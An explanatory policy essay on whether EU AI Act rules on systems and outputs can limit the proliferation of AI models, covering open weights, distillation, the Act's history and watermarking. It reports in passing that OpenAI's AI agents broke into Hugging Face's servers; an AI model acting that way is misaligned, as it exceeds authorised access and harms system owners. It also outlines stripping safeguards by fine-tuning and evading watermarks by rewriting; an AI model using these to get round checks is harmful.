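# Can EU rules on AI applications and AI-generated content control the spread of AI models?

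## How AI models spread and which parts of EU law apply

The Artificial Intelligence Act, the European Union's general law on AI, entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages until August 2028. Many of these duties concern what people do with AI, such as sorting job applications, scoring borrowers or producing a fake photograph of a politician. The products that do these things run on AI models, and anyone with enough hardware can download, copy, alter and run some of the most capable ones. The spread of capable models beyond the supervision of developers and regulators is usually called proliferation. Whether rules about products and their outputs can limit it depends on what is spreading and which part of it the law covers.

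### Model, system and output

In early 2023, the chatbot ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI, ran on a model called GPT-3.5. The model consisted of an architecture, which is the plan for a long calculation, and weights, which are the numbers used in that calculation and adjusted during training. Members of the public couldn't use the model on its own because it had nowhere to type. ChatGPT was the AI system, which combined GPT-3.5 with a chat window and the other parts of the service. If a user asked for a letter to a landlord, the letter was the output, and the user could print it, edit it or post it online without OpenAI's knowledge.

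*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026), a review of 896 academic papers and more than 80 policy and technical documents, defines a model as trained parameters plus architecture, and a system as the model plus other components, including an interface. The AI Act draws a similar line. The European Commission explains in its answers to common questions that a model is an essential component of a system and becomes a system only when somebody adds further parts, such as a user interface. The boundary is not entirely firm, however. The review found 83 definitions of "AI system" but only 43 of "AI model", and EU law defines a general-purpose AI model, one that can perform a wide range of tasks and go into many products, without first defining a model.

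In 2023, the Italian data protection authority banned ChatGPT in Italy on the ground that OpenAI had breached EU privacy law when it collected and processed the personal data used to train GPT-3.5. The service returned after OpenAI added disclosures. Sun and colleagues point out that the restriction applied to the service, while the disputed data may have stayed in the model. Acting against the system is sometimes right, though. In a Chinese case that Sun and colleagues also discuss, a court convicted the developers of the AlienChat app over obscene material. It blamed the developers rather than the maker of the underlying model, because parts they had added around the model had led it to produce the material.

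### Four routes out of the developer's hands

Models spread most visibly when developers publish their weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an international expert review, ranks developers' options from giving outsiders no access, to offering access through an app or an API (a channel by which other software sends requests), to letting anyone download the model, sometimes with its training data and code. A model with downloadable weights is called an open-weight model, even if its training data and code are not public. Examples include Meta's Llama 4, R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, published in August 2025 as the company's first open-weight language models since 2019.

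The gap between these models and the best closed ones is roughly the time a regulator has before an ability becomes available to everyone. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, cite a 2024 estimate of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the gap at less than a year, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) put it at several months. Benchmark scores measure ability only roughly, so the exact figures don't mean much. Still, it seems safe to assume that downloadable models will fairly soon be able to do whatever the leading closed models can do now.

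A closed model can also spread against its developer's will. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, which makes their weights attractive to criminals and states. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, but cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers. In April 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that outsiders had gained unauthorised access to a model that its American developer, Anthropic, had billed as too dangerous to release, reportedly by guessing where it was located. Such access is less serious than theft of the weights, because a company can shut intruders out of a model on its own servers but cannot take back stolen weights.

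Distillation passes some of a strong model's abilities to a weaker one without requiring a stolen copy of the strong model's file. A developer sends the strong model large numbers of questions and trains the weaker model on the answers. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories of distilling the company's Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. It attributes over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The laboratories bought access from resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, so banning an account achieved little. When Anthropic released a new model during the MiniMax campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its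 traffic to it within 24 hours.

These are one company's accusations against its competitors, in a text that also argues for US export controls on chips. Just Security reports that OpenAI has made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a US House of Representatives committee. Anthropic gives specific counts of the exchanges and explains how it traced them. It also asserts that its rivals' progress depends in significant part on what they extracted, but it provides no measurement of this.

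The last route is through modified copies, which can themselves spread by the other routes. Anyone who holds the weights can fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on new data, for example to teach it a minority language or legal drafting. Fine-tuning can also stop the model from refusing dangerous requests. The Centre for Future Generations' *Can open-weight models ever be safe* reports thousands of versions stripped of their safeguards on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Özcan and colleagues describe research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training, and standard tests often failed to detect the change.

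The routes can also combine. A laboratory can distil an ability from a closed model and publish the resulting weights. Others can then remove the safeguards from their copies. The company that first built the ability then has no contract with the people using it and usually does not know who they are.

### Why nobody can take a published model back

Suppose a developer learns, a month after release, that its model gives usable help with something dangerous. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can change the filters or retrain the model, and every user gets the new version. If the weights are public, the developer can ask Hugging Face or the code-sharing site GitHub to delete the files. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, deletion is a real barrier to casual misusers. Copies that people have already saved or uploaded elsewhere remain available.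 The developer can also publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it, and people who want the dangerous help have good reason to keep the old one.

Licence terms are a weak substitute for control. Özcan and colleagues give the example of Meta's open-weight models, which users allegedly adapted for Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited this. Technical protection is somewhat more promising. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites evidence that removing harmful material from training data can prevent malicious fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training. However, the model may also lose useful abilities. Researchers are also trying to put identifying patterns into weights to trace copies to their origin, but making these patterns survive modification is an open problem.

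Developers therefore have to take most precautions before release. Testing the model as released is not enough, because developers also need to know what it could do after a hostile user has retrained it. OpenAI tested maliciously fine-tuned versions of its gpt-oss models and reported that they stayed below its thresholds for high capability. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats such tests as necessary, but adds that it remains unclear how to estimate the worst case rigorously.

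The evidence for these feared harms varies greatly in strength. Abusive imagery is already causing harm. "Nudification" apps turn an ordinary photograph into a realistic nude, and by 2026 they were common enough for EU legislators to write a specific ban. Cyberattacks and biological misuse are partly forecasts. Özcan and colleagues report a broad expert consensus that future models will probably give significant help to motivated people of average expertise, in tasks that range from automated hacking to creating new pathogens. They also acknowledged in July 2025 that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but argued that waiting for it would be a harmful way to learn. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that people had used Claude in ways that could support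 the development of biological weapons. Anthropic banned and reported the accounts, which it could do because Claude runs on a closed system that the company oversees, whereas people who download a model can run it without an account.

Loss of control means an AI system acts in ways nobody can direct or stop. It is the most speculative of these fears, and it could happen without a malicious user. A company that builds on an open-weight model inherits the model's flaws, including any ability to get around monitoring, and the original developer cannot repair every copy.

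Open-weight models also help defenders, and a plain ban would remove that benefit. In a July 2026 letter, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, conceded that open-weight models carry "real and distinct risks" but urged policymakers not to prohibit them, because defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. CBS News reports that after OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, Hugging Face investigated with open-weight models because the safeguards of leading closed models had wrongly flagged its reverse engineering as an attack. A common way to weigh these considerations is to estimate marginal risk, meaning how much a particular release adds to what people can already do with existing tools. But a long series of releases can add a lot in total even if each one adds little.

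### The layers of the AI Act

The AI Act places duties mainly on providers and deployers. A provider develops a model or system and places it on the market, which means making it available in the EU for the first time. A deployer uses a system professionally. Article 2 of the Act (reproduced by ETO, a research group with an archive of AI laws) also covers providers outside Europe that place a system or a general-purpose model on the EU market. The dates below are those in force since the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Omnibus", amended the Act in July 2026.

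| Layer | Object | Party bound | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | Systems for banned ends, such as social scoring | Providers and deployers | 2 February 2025; 2 December 2026 for the ban on systems that generate intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| High-risk uses | Systems for sensitive tasks, such as recruitment or credit scoring; safety components of products such as medical devices | Mainly providers; some duties for deployers | 2 December 2027 for sensitive tasks; 2 August 2028 for products |
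| Transparency duties | Chatbots and AI-generated content | Providers and deployers | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for marking the output of generators already on the market |
| General-purpose models | The model itself, whatever its use | Provider of the model | 2 August 2025; 2 August 2027 for models already on the market |
| Systemic-risk models | The most capable general-purpose models | Provider of the model | The same dates as for other general-purpose models |

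The Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready on time. It did not change the start date for general-purpose models, so the duties for models now apply well before those for recruitment software. Systems that fall into none of the categories carry no obligations under the Act. The European Commission estimated when preparing its proposal that 85% of AI systems would be in this group.

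The rules on prohibited practices, high-risk uses and transparency apply only to AI systems. A file of model weights on its own has no interface and is not yet a system. The rules do cover some people who hold copies of a model. For example, a company that builds a recruitment tool on a downloaded model is the provider of that tool and is responsible for it. However, a private person who runs a model at home is not a deployer.

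The duties for models fill part of this gap, so it is out of date to call the Act a law about applications. The European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) describes the Act as regulating systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) sets out. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers that do not comply. Providers of systemic-risk models also have risk-management duties, and a model is presumed to be in this class if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some of the obligations if they meet certain conditions.

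### Three questions for every rule

A rule can cover AI models without affecting how they spread. Its effect on their spread depends on who has the duty, when it applies, and whether it still works once third parties have copies.

A legal duty may fall on the original developer, a company that altered the model, a website that hosts the file or the person who types the request. Authorities can easily find a large developer but will struggle to find an anonymous user. Timing also matters, because publication cannot be undone. A duty that applies before release can change what the developer releases or stop the release, while one that begins with use or after a harm applies when copies may already be in circulation.

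Copies are the hardest part of a model's spread for any law to control, as OpenAI's products illustrate. In 2023, an Italian order to one company, OpenAI, was enough to make ChatGPT unavailable to users in Italy. A similar order about gpt-oss-120b could stop OpenAI from distributing the model, and an order to Hugging Face could bring down the download page, but people could still run the copies they had already saved.

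## The 2021 proposal: a law about uses, and why rules for models were added

The AI Act had no chapter on models when the European Commission proposed it on 21 April 2021. *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021), the Commission's web page presenting the text, describes the proposal's aim as addressing "risks of specific uses of AI", sorted into four levels from unacceptable to minimal. A developer who published a capable model with many possible uses would have had almost no duties. Negotiators added duties for such developers in December 2023, after a long argument over whether the law should regulate models at all.

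### How the proposal sorted AI systems

The Commission took its method from EU product-safety law, which covers goods such as toys, lifts and medical devices. A manufacturer checks a product against legal requirements before selling it, attaches a CE mark and deals with problems that turn up later. Smuha (2025), in *The European Union's AI Act*, traces this choice to a Commission White Paper of February 2020. Smuha objects that AI is usually part of a larger social and technical system, so it is a mistake to regulate it like a toy or fertiliser.

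According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum*, published with the proposal, a system's "intended purpose" determined whether it was high-risk. The provider set that purpose in the instructions for use, the sales material and the technical documentation. The proposal had the same two high-risk groups as the final Act: safety components of products that needed an outside inspection, and systems whose purpose appeared on a list of sensitive uses. The Commission could add uses to this list, but only within eight fixed areas.

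Under the proposal, a company that wanted to sell software for ranking job applicants would have had to identify the risks of normal use and foreseeable misuse, test and document the software, and make sure that people could oversee it. The company would then have assessed its own compliance and registered the software in a public EU database before selling it. A substantial change to the software would have required a new assessment. Under Article 9, tests did not "need to go beyond what is necessary to achieve" the software's purpose.

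### Why a model with no fixed purpose fell outside

Suppose a laboratory trains a large language model and publishes the weights with a note that the model produces text. Producing text is not on the list of sensitive uses, and the laboratory has not offered the model for recruitment or policing. The model is therefore not high-risk, and the laboratory does not have to assess its risks, test it or register it. The tests in Article 9 would also be hard to apply, because they measure a system against its purpose and this model has no specific purpose. A recital (an explanatory passage that creates no duties by itself) said only that suppliers of pre-trained models should cooperate, "as appropriate", with the companies that use them and with the authorities.

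Under the proposal, as under the final Act, a company that built a recruitment tool on the model would have had the main duties, whether it rented the model or downloaded a copy. But the proposal would have done little about a person who downloaded the model to write phishing emails, because phishing was not on the list and the proposal, like the final Act, did not cover private, non-professional use.

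National governments then tried to write the exclusion into the law through the Council, where they negotiate EU legislation under a rotating presidency. In November 2021, a year before ChatGPT was released, the Slovenian presidency circulated a new Article 52a, which Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) describes. It said that general-purpose systems, such as those for translation or answering questions, "should not be considered as having an intended purpose". They would come under the regulation only if somebody used them in combination with a high-risk application.

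### Should the law regulate uses or models?

The main argument for regulating uses is that harm depends on context. A translation error that is a nuisance in a restaurant menu can be a disaster in an asylum interview. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) write in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* that lawmakers could conceivably have kept the original framework even after ChatGPT. Since people use a model only as part of a system, the system's provider could have remained responsible, and the same system could have faced different rules for different uses. The paper is from CERRE, a Brussels think tank, and the project's supporters included Amazon and Microsoft, which both sell access to models.

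Rules about uses also tend to stay relevant longer. A rule on hiring software can apply whether the software runs on hand-written logic or a neural network. Meyers and colleagues give an example from telecoms of a rule that depended on the technology. A 2002 EU directive defined a communications service as one that mainly conveys signals, which turned out to exclude internet calls through Skype. Telephone companies and Skype offered much the same service under different rules until the EU changed the definition. Rules for models carry a similar risk, because lawmakers may decide which models to cover using a technical measure that soon goes out of date.

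Cost is another consideration, since the European Commission wanted to impose burdens only where a system was likely to pose high risks. Volunteers who publish a model cannot foresee every product that others will build on it, but a company that sells one of these products knows its purpose and has revenue to pay for compliance.

One argument against regulating only uses is that a company renting access to a model usually cannot inspect its training data or retrain it. Meyers and colleagues describe a resulting dispute in which companies building systems argued that they could not take responsibility for risks in the model, while model developers argued that they could not take responsibility for risks that arose only in somebody else's product. It is also wasteful for many companies to look for the same flaw in the same model. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*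 (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) cites Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, who wrote that Parliament wanted early testing and documentation so that developers would catch problems such as language bias whatever the final application.

Outsiders as well as the developer can test a model. They can often examine an open-weight model more closely than a closed one, but usually only after publication, when the developer can no longer withhold it.

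The other objection is that people who use a model unlawfully will ignore rules on use. Regulators can find and penalise an employer or a bank, but Gstrein and colleagues include phishing and ransomware among the misuses of general-purpose AI, and the people behind those already ignore the criminal law. This seems the most serious objection where the spread of models is concerned. Rules on use can make lawful products safer, including those built on downloaded copies, but they don't affect who obtains the model. Duties on the developer wouldn't restrain a criminal who has a copy either, but they might change what the developer publishes.

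### ChatGPT and the LLaMA leak

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Gstrein and colleagues cite an estimate that it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023. According to Meyers and colleagues, ChatGPT cast doubt on two assumptions behind the proposal. The first was that each system has a specific purpose, but people used ChatGPT for anything that involved text. The second was that the company selling a system is also responsible for the model inside it, but OpenAI's models could run in other companies' products, such as Microsoft's Copilot assistant.

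ChatGPT sped up a debate that was already under way. The Council adopted its negotiating position on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's launch, and this time the text covered general-purpose systems. Smuha calls the new provisions modest and connects them with ChatGPT's popularity. But the dates make it unlikely that ChatGPT prompted them, because governments had already been exchanging drafts on the subject for a year.

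A few months later, Meta lost control of a model. On 24 February 2023, it announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 billion to 65 billion weights, which researchers could apply for under a non-commercial licence. About a week later, somebody posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan, and people shared copies through BitTorrent, which needs no central server. Meta asked websites to remove the files, but it could not recall the copies people had already downloaded. By mid-March, researchers at Stanford University had spent less than $600 to fine-tune the smallest LLaMA model on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model. The result, Alpaca, could follow instructions much as a chatbot does.

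The 2021 proposal offered very little against any of this. Meta had not marketed LLaMA for a listed use, and most of the people downloading it were not selling high-risk products. Meta's licence did not bind strangers who found the files online. ChatGPT's influence on the negotiators is well documented, but the leak's influence is hard to judge. LLaMA is still the more relevant case for proliferation, because a large company had tried to choose who received its model and had failed within days.

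### Parliament's text and its opponents

The position that the European Parliament adopted on 14 June 2023 included duties for developers of "foundation models", large models that others can adapt to many tasks. These duties, in a new Article 28b, applied however the model was eventually used. EleutherAI's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act* sets out the open-source developers' objections. EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory that publishes its models, signed the paper with Creative Commons, GitHub, Hugging Face, LAION and Open Future.

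Many objections were practical. Article 28b required a quality management system, and such a system normally needs a finished product and staff who know the law. Developers had to record energy use, but volunteers often train models on computers that someone else runs. Developers also had to keep documentation for ten years, and it was unclear who would do this for an informal group. EleutherAI, for example, had worked for nearly three years without being a legal entity. Parliament had exempted non-commercial open-source components from the Act, but its text appeared to withhold that exemption from foundation models, and Hugging Face hosted several hundred models that met the definition.

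The signatories did accept some rules for models. They proposed that all foundation models on the market or in service should meet basic requirements on risk assessment, data and documentation. Heavier duties would apply only to models that companies deployed commercially or that passed a threshold set by regulators. This was a sensible way to spare volunteers the heavier duties, and the final Act has a similar two-level structure. But the signatories also wanted the law to state that putting components in a public repository does not count as placing them on the market. That would have exempted the act by which open-weight models spread. GitHub and Hugging Face had a commercial interest in this exemption because they host such repositories.

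France, Germany and Italy also resisted rules for models. In November 2023 they agreed a joint paper which maintained that the Act "regulates the application of AI and not the technology as such" (Rinke, *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation*, Reuters). They proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models, and Euractiv (2023) reported that there would be no sanctions at first. France and Germany had young model developers, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, which may help explain the position. In ANSA's *France, Germany, Italy must not undermine AI Act* (2023), Agnès Callamard, the head of Amnesty International, accused the three countries of giving in to the technology industry's claims about lost innovation.

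The joint paper followed the logic of the 2021 proposal. It was weak on enforcement, because if a developer broke a code by publishing a dangerous model, a sanction introduced later would not undo the release.

### What the compromise added

Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023 after a session that lasted 36 hours, according to Gstrein and colleagues. They kept the rules on uses and added the separate chapter on general-purpose models, with heavier duties for systemic-risk models. The codes favoured by the three governments remained as a voluntary way to show compliance with binding rules. Parliament approved the Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46.

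The compromise applies to developers at or before release, whether or not anyone has chosen a use for the model. The Act defines a general-purpose model by its abilities "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market", so offering a model as a download does not by itself exempt the developer. However, the compromise probably would not have prevented the LLaMA leak. The definition excludes models used for research before they reach the market, and Meta could have argued that LLaMA was one. Providers of systemic-risk models must protect them against theft, but by the usual estimate, training the largest LLaMA model took about a twentieth of the computation at which the Act presumes systemic risk.

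Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the new chapter left a gap. The Act recognises systemic risk in models, but a model affects the world only through systems. The Act imposes few requirements beyond transparency on a product built on a systemic-risk model unless the product's use is high-risk. A company could therefore put a very powerful model into a product that the Act treats as harmless, and the product would escape close scrutiny.

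This gap is narrower than Carey suggests. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm that spreads through products built on a model, so the model's provider has to consider such harm. Meyers and colleagues add that general market-surveillance law applies to every AI system the Act covers. A provider with reason to believe its system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must inform the authorities, even if the system is not high-risk.

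The 2026 Omnibus also improved supervision. According to DLA Piper (2026), the provisional agreement would have the Commission's AI Office supervise systems built on a model from the same provider or corporate group, as well as systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce, lists exceptions in which national authorities remain responsible, including law enforcement and financial institutions. This lets one regulator see both the model and the product when the same company makes them, but not when a small company builds a product on a downloaded model.

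Carey considers heavier duties for such companies and for businesses that fine-tune models, but warns that these duties could overwhelm small firms and divide responsibility among too many parties. The duties also would not apply to anyone who runs an altered copy privately without offering a product. Closing the gap would therefore make commercial products safer but do little to control the spread of models.

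Carey also objects that the Act gives developers too much say over which risks count. Developers helped draft the code of practice for models, and Carey expects them to favour risks they can measure. A draft of the code moved risks to fundamental rights to a list of risks for possible consideration. This bias may matter less for proliferation, because developers can at least partly test whether a model helps with cyberattacks or dangerous biology.

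Meyers and colleagues find a different weakness in the compromise: the Act assumes a fairly simple chain in which one company makes a model, another builds a system on it and a third uses the system. In practice, developers train models on the outputs of other models, and a single product may combine several models. Information about accidents can easily get lost between these companies. The provider of a systemic-risk model must report serious incidents to the authorities but has no specific duty to warn the companies that have built products on it, and those companies have no duty to tell the provider about incidents in their products. Providers of less capable general-purpose models have no specific duty to report incidents, even fatal ones.

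Their remedy is to make everyone in the chain share the information that others need after release. This could work well for rented models, because the developer has a contract with each customer, but the developer of a downloadable model often does not know who has it. Hosting platforms might pass on warnings and updates, but Meyers and colleagues point out that the Act does not clearly define the platforms' role. It defines a distributor as someone who supplies AI systems, whereas these platforms mostly offer models. A platform also cannot carry out many of a provider's duties for a model it did not train.

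## Marking AI-generated content and training on it

A developer that no longer knows who holds its model may still be able to recognise the model's output if it carries a mark. Article 50 of the AI Act requires most generators of text, images, audio and video to mark their output. It also covers chatbots and deepfakes, which are AI-made images, recordings or videos that could pass for genuine. Lawmakers wrote the article to reduce deception, and it doesn't limit who may hold a model. But output also matters for the spread of models, because a developer can train a new model on text generated by an existing one.

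### The duties in Article 50

Providers of chatbots and similar systems must make sure people know they are dealing with AI. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, this duty applies when a system holds a genuine two-way exchange directly with a person. It does not apply to software that works only in the background, or where a reasonably well-informed person would find it obvious that they were talking to a machine. A bank's support bot that signs its messages "Anna" would need a notice. *EU AI Act* (2026), the law firm Orrick's comparison of the Act with the Commission's July 2026 guidelines, adds that AI agents, which carry out tasks for somebody, should also disclose whom they are acting for.

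Providers of generative AI systems must mark the output in a form that software can read, so that others can detect it as AI-generated. The guidelines exempt source code, very short strings of characters and output that only other machines process. They also exempt standard editing, such as correcting spelling or removing red eyes from a photograph, but summarising a text or replacing a face requires a mark. The marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable only "as far as this is technically feasible", and providers may take costs into account.

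Deployers must label deepfakes visibly by the time somebody first sees or hears them, and the provider's hidden mark is not enough. The Commission counts depictions of invented people and events as deepfakes if they could plausibly exist. Deployers must also label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has checked its substance and somebody takes editorial responsibility. A private person who makes a deepfake and posts it on social media is not a deployer and has no duty to label it, which leaves a large gap because much of what circulates on social media comes from private accounts.

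These duties have applied since 2 August 2026. Providers whose generators were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks, but the other duties had no grace period. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small firms, the limit is the lower of the two, as Mondaq explains.

The Act generally exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, but Osborne (2025) points out in *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* that the exemption does not cover high-risk systems, prohibited practices or systems subject to Article 50. A volunteer who puts a free image generator online must therefore mark its pictures. This makes sense for a rule about deception, because a fake photograph of a minister misleads people just as much if the generator was free.

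A volunteer who publishes only a model's weights has no duty to mark its output, because Article 50 covers only systems. But on many model pages, Hugging Face adds a small window where visitors can try the model. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, found it hard to identify the provider in such cases, since Hugging Face supplies the interface and the model's owner controls the model.

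### How a mark gets into a picture or a text

An image file has pixels and also text fields, called metadata, that can record the camera, the date or the name of the AI tool. Anyone can edit or delete these fields. A cryptographic signature makes edits detectable, because it no longer matches a changed record, but it does not prevent deletion. The most widely used standard for signed records comes from C2PA, an industry coalition that Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others launched in 2021.

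A watermark is part of the content. In a picture, it consists of slight changes to the pixels that people cannot see but a matching detector can find. Some image generators build a picture by gradually removing random noise, and their developers can hide a pattern in the initial noise. Copying the pixels into a new file deletes the metadata but keeps the watermark.

A text watermark has to be in the choice of words, because text has no pixels to adjust. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) describes SynthID-Text, which Google has used in its Gemini products since 2024. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability and draws one at random according to those probabilities. SynthID-Text draws several candidates this way, then uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to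 calculate a score for each. The candidates are compared in a small tournament that favors higher scores, and the winner becomes the next token. Where "large" and "big" would both do, the key helps decide between them without the reader noticing.

The detector, which has the same key, recalculates the scores and averages them. In a simple version, every token scores 0 or 1, and unmarked text averages about 0.5, while marked text averages somewhat more. The average also varies by chance, typically by 0.5/√n for a passage of n tokens. That is 0.05 for 100 tokens and 0.025 for 400, so a small preference can be detected only in a long passage. The method also requires that the model have several suitable words to choose from. When asked for the capital of France, it has almost no choice, so the key has almost no effect.

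### What the Transparency Code asks and who signed it

The Act lets providers choose the technique, but the voluntary code of practice that the Commission published on 10 June 2026 (the "Transparency Code") is much more specific. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), signatories must normally use both signed metadata and an invisible watermark, because no single technique is reliable enough. Plain text, such as a chatbot's reply, cannot carry metadata, so it needs only the watermark, and texts under 200 tokens need no mark. IPTC, which sets metadata standards for news publishers, notes that the Code does not name C2PA but describes requirements that only C2PA currently meets.

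Signatories must also offer a detection tool, generally for free. For now, they may restrict detection of plain text to authorities, researchers, journalists and fact-checkers, because the results are less reliable. Each company's tool recognises only that company's marks, so a fact-checker with a suspicious picture has to try one tool after another. By 2 February 2027, signatories must have a way to direct a query to the right tool.

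The drafters considered asking more of people who publish weights. According to Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2025), the first draft suggested training marking techniques into the weights of open-weight models, to make compliance easier for companies that build on them. *Submission COP Second draft* (2026), by WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works with video, still listed open-weight models among the four areas where the text needed strengthening. According to the law firm PLMJ, the final Code recommends that the model incorporate watermarking. Developers who provide only a model may sign the Code, but Article 50 does not bind them.

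The first list of signatories had over 180 organisations, and by 18 November 2026 the European Commission counted 266. Only 103 of these had signed the section for providers of generators, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, which develop some of the most capable open-weight models, are not on the list, nor is the American developer xAI. Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, named the computer maker Lenovo as the only Chinese signatory in August. It suggests that Chinese developers may fear trouble at home over exporting their models, but quotes no developer on the subject.

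Signing the Code is voluntary. The European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* explains that non-signatories must show by other means that they comply with the law and can expect more questions from the authorities. Some non-signatories still mark their content. In a test in September 2026, pictures and videos from xAI's Grok carried signed metadata, and those from Kling, a Chinese video and image generator, carried ordinary metadata and a visible watermark. China has its own labelling rules for AI-generated content.

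### How many generators mark their output

The fullest survey, a 2025 study by Rijsbosch and colleagues, predates the marking duty. It covered 50 widely used image generators chosen from search results, Apple's app store and Hugging Face. The researchers had each generator produce at least two pictures, normally one of a PhD student and one of Donald Trump in a McDonald's, and then searched the files, the documentation and any available code for marks. They found machine-readable marks in 19 of the 50 systems (38%). Twelve used metadata and eight used invisible watermarks. Nine systems put a visible label on their pictures, but five of these let users remove it, for example by paying for a subscription.

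Eight out of ten companies that had built both the model and the product marked their output, but few apps that used somebody else's model did. *AI Watermarking* (2026) lists only Google, Meta and Amazon as having deployed invisible watermarks by September 2025. That list is probably too short, since the earlier survey had found an invisible watermark in Stability AI's DreamStudio, but the practice was clearly unusual.

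Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, checked again on 21 September 2026, after the duty had begun but during the grace period for existing generators. They asked ten popular tools for a realistic picture and video of a person walking down a street. Some tools made only one kind, so this gave 17 files, of which 15 (88%) carried a detectable signal. This figure can't be compared directly with the earlier 38%, because the ten tools came mostly from large companies, which were already marking their output in 2025, and the sample left out the small apps that had lagged behind. Nobody has yet published a similar survey of small apps since the grace period ended.

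### How well the marks survive

The same researchers uploaded the files to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube and waited 24 hours to see whether the platforms would label them automatically. The platforms labelled 36 of 59 uploads, or 61%. Instagram did best with 14 of 17, and X did worst with 7 of 17. Instagram and X labelled OpenAI's files, which carried several kinds of signal, but TikTok and YouTube did not. When the researchers downloaded their posts, most of the original signals were gone. The only ones left were those that Google's and OpenAI's own detection tools could find. The test was small, but it supports the Code's demand for a second layer.

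The result was worse for real posts. Rijsbosch and colleagues also examined 500 posts, most of them found with keywords such as "war" and "flood", and judged which were deepfakes. Platforms had labelled only 33% of those deepfakes. People can disagree about what counts as a deepfake, and the posts were not a random sample of social media, so the exact percentage is not very reliable. Many of the posts may also have come from tools that add no marks, which would have left platforms with no mark to detect.

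Nemecek and colleagues tested text watermarking with the public version of SynthID-Text on two open-weight models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They generated answers to 500 questions with and without the watermark and set the detector so that it would wrongly flag 1% of unmarked texts. It recognised 39% of marked passages at 200 tokens, the shortest length for which the Code requires a watermark, and 56% to 59% at 400. Google's and Anthropic's own detectors may do better, because this test used a basic scoring method, but outsiders cannot check.

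The watermark did not noticeably harm the quality of prose. On 364 programming problems, it lowered the share of correct solutions by about three percentage points for Llama and had no measurable effect for Gemma. Detecting the watermark in code worked barely better than chance. Nemecek and colleagues treat this as a possible failure to comply, but it may not matter legally because the Commission's guidelines exclude source code from the marking duty.

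Anthropic has put a watermark based on the same method into every Claude model released after 2 August 2026. Some users protested, and a tool meant to remove the watermark collected more than ten thousand stars, a kind of bookmark, on GitHub within a week, although nobody had shown that it worked. Earlier research suggests that text watermarks usually survive light editing. Rewriting with a second model weakens them considerably, and translation removes them. Better design is unlikely to solve this completely. *Watermarking* (Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri, 2026) starts from the result that strong watermarking is impossible against somebody who keeps adapting the attack. The proof assumes an attacker who can produce rewrites and judge their quality, and a downloaded model can help with both.

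### Why marks are hard to guarantee on a downloaded model

When Gemini generates text on Google's servers, Google runs the software that picks each word and applies the watermarking key. People who download an open-weight model run this software themselves and can choose a version without watermarking. They can also leave out metadata, which the surrounding program adds to the file after the model has generated the content. Developers therefore cannot make anyone use the marking software they publish with a model, even if it is good.

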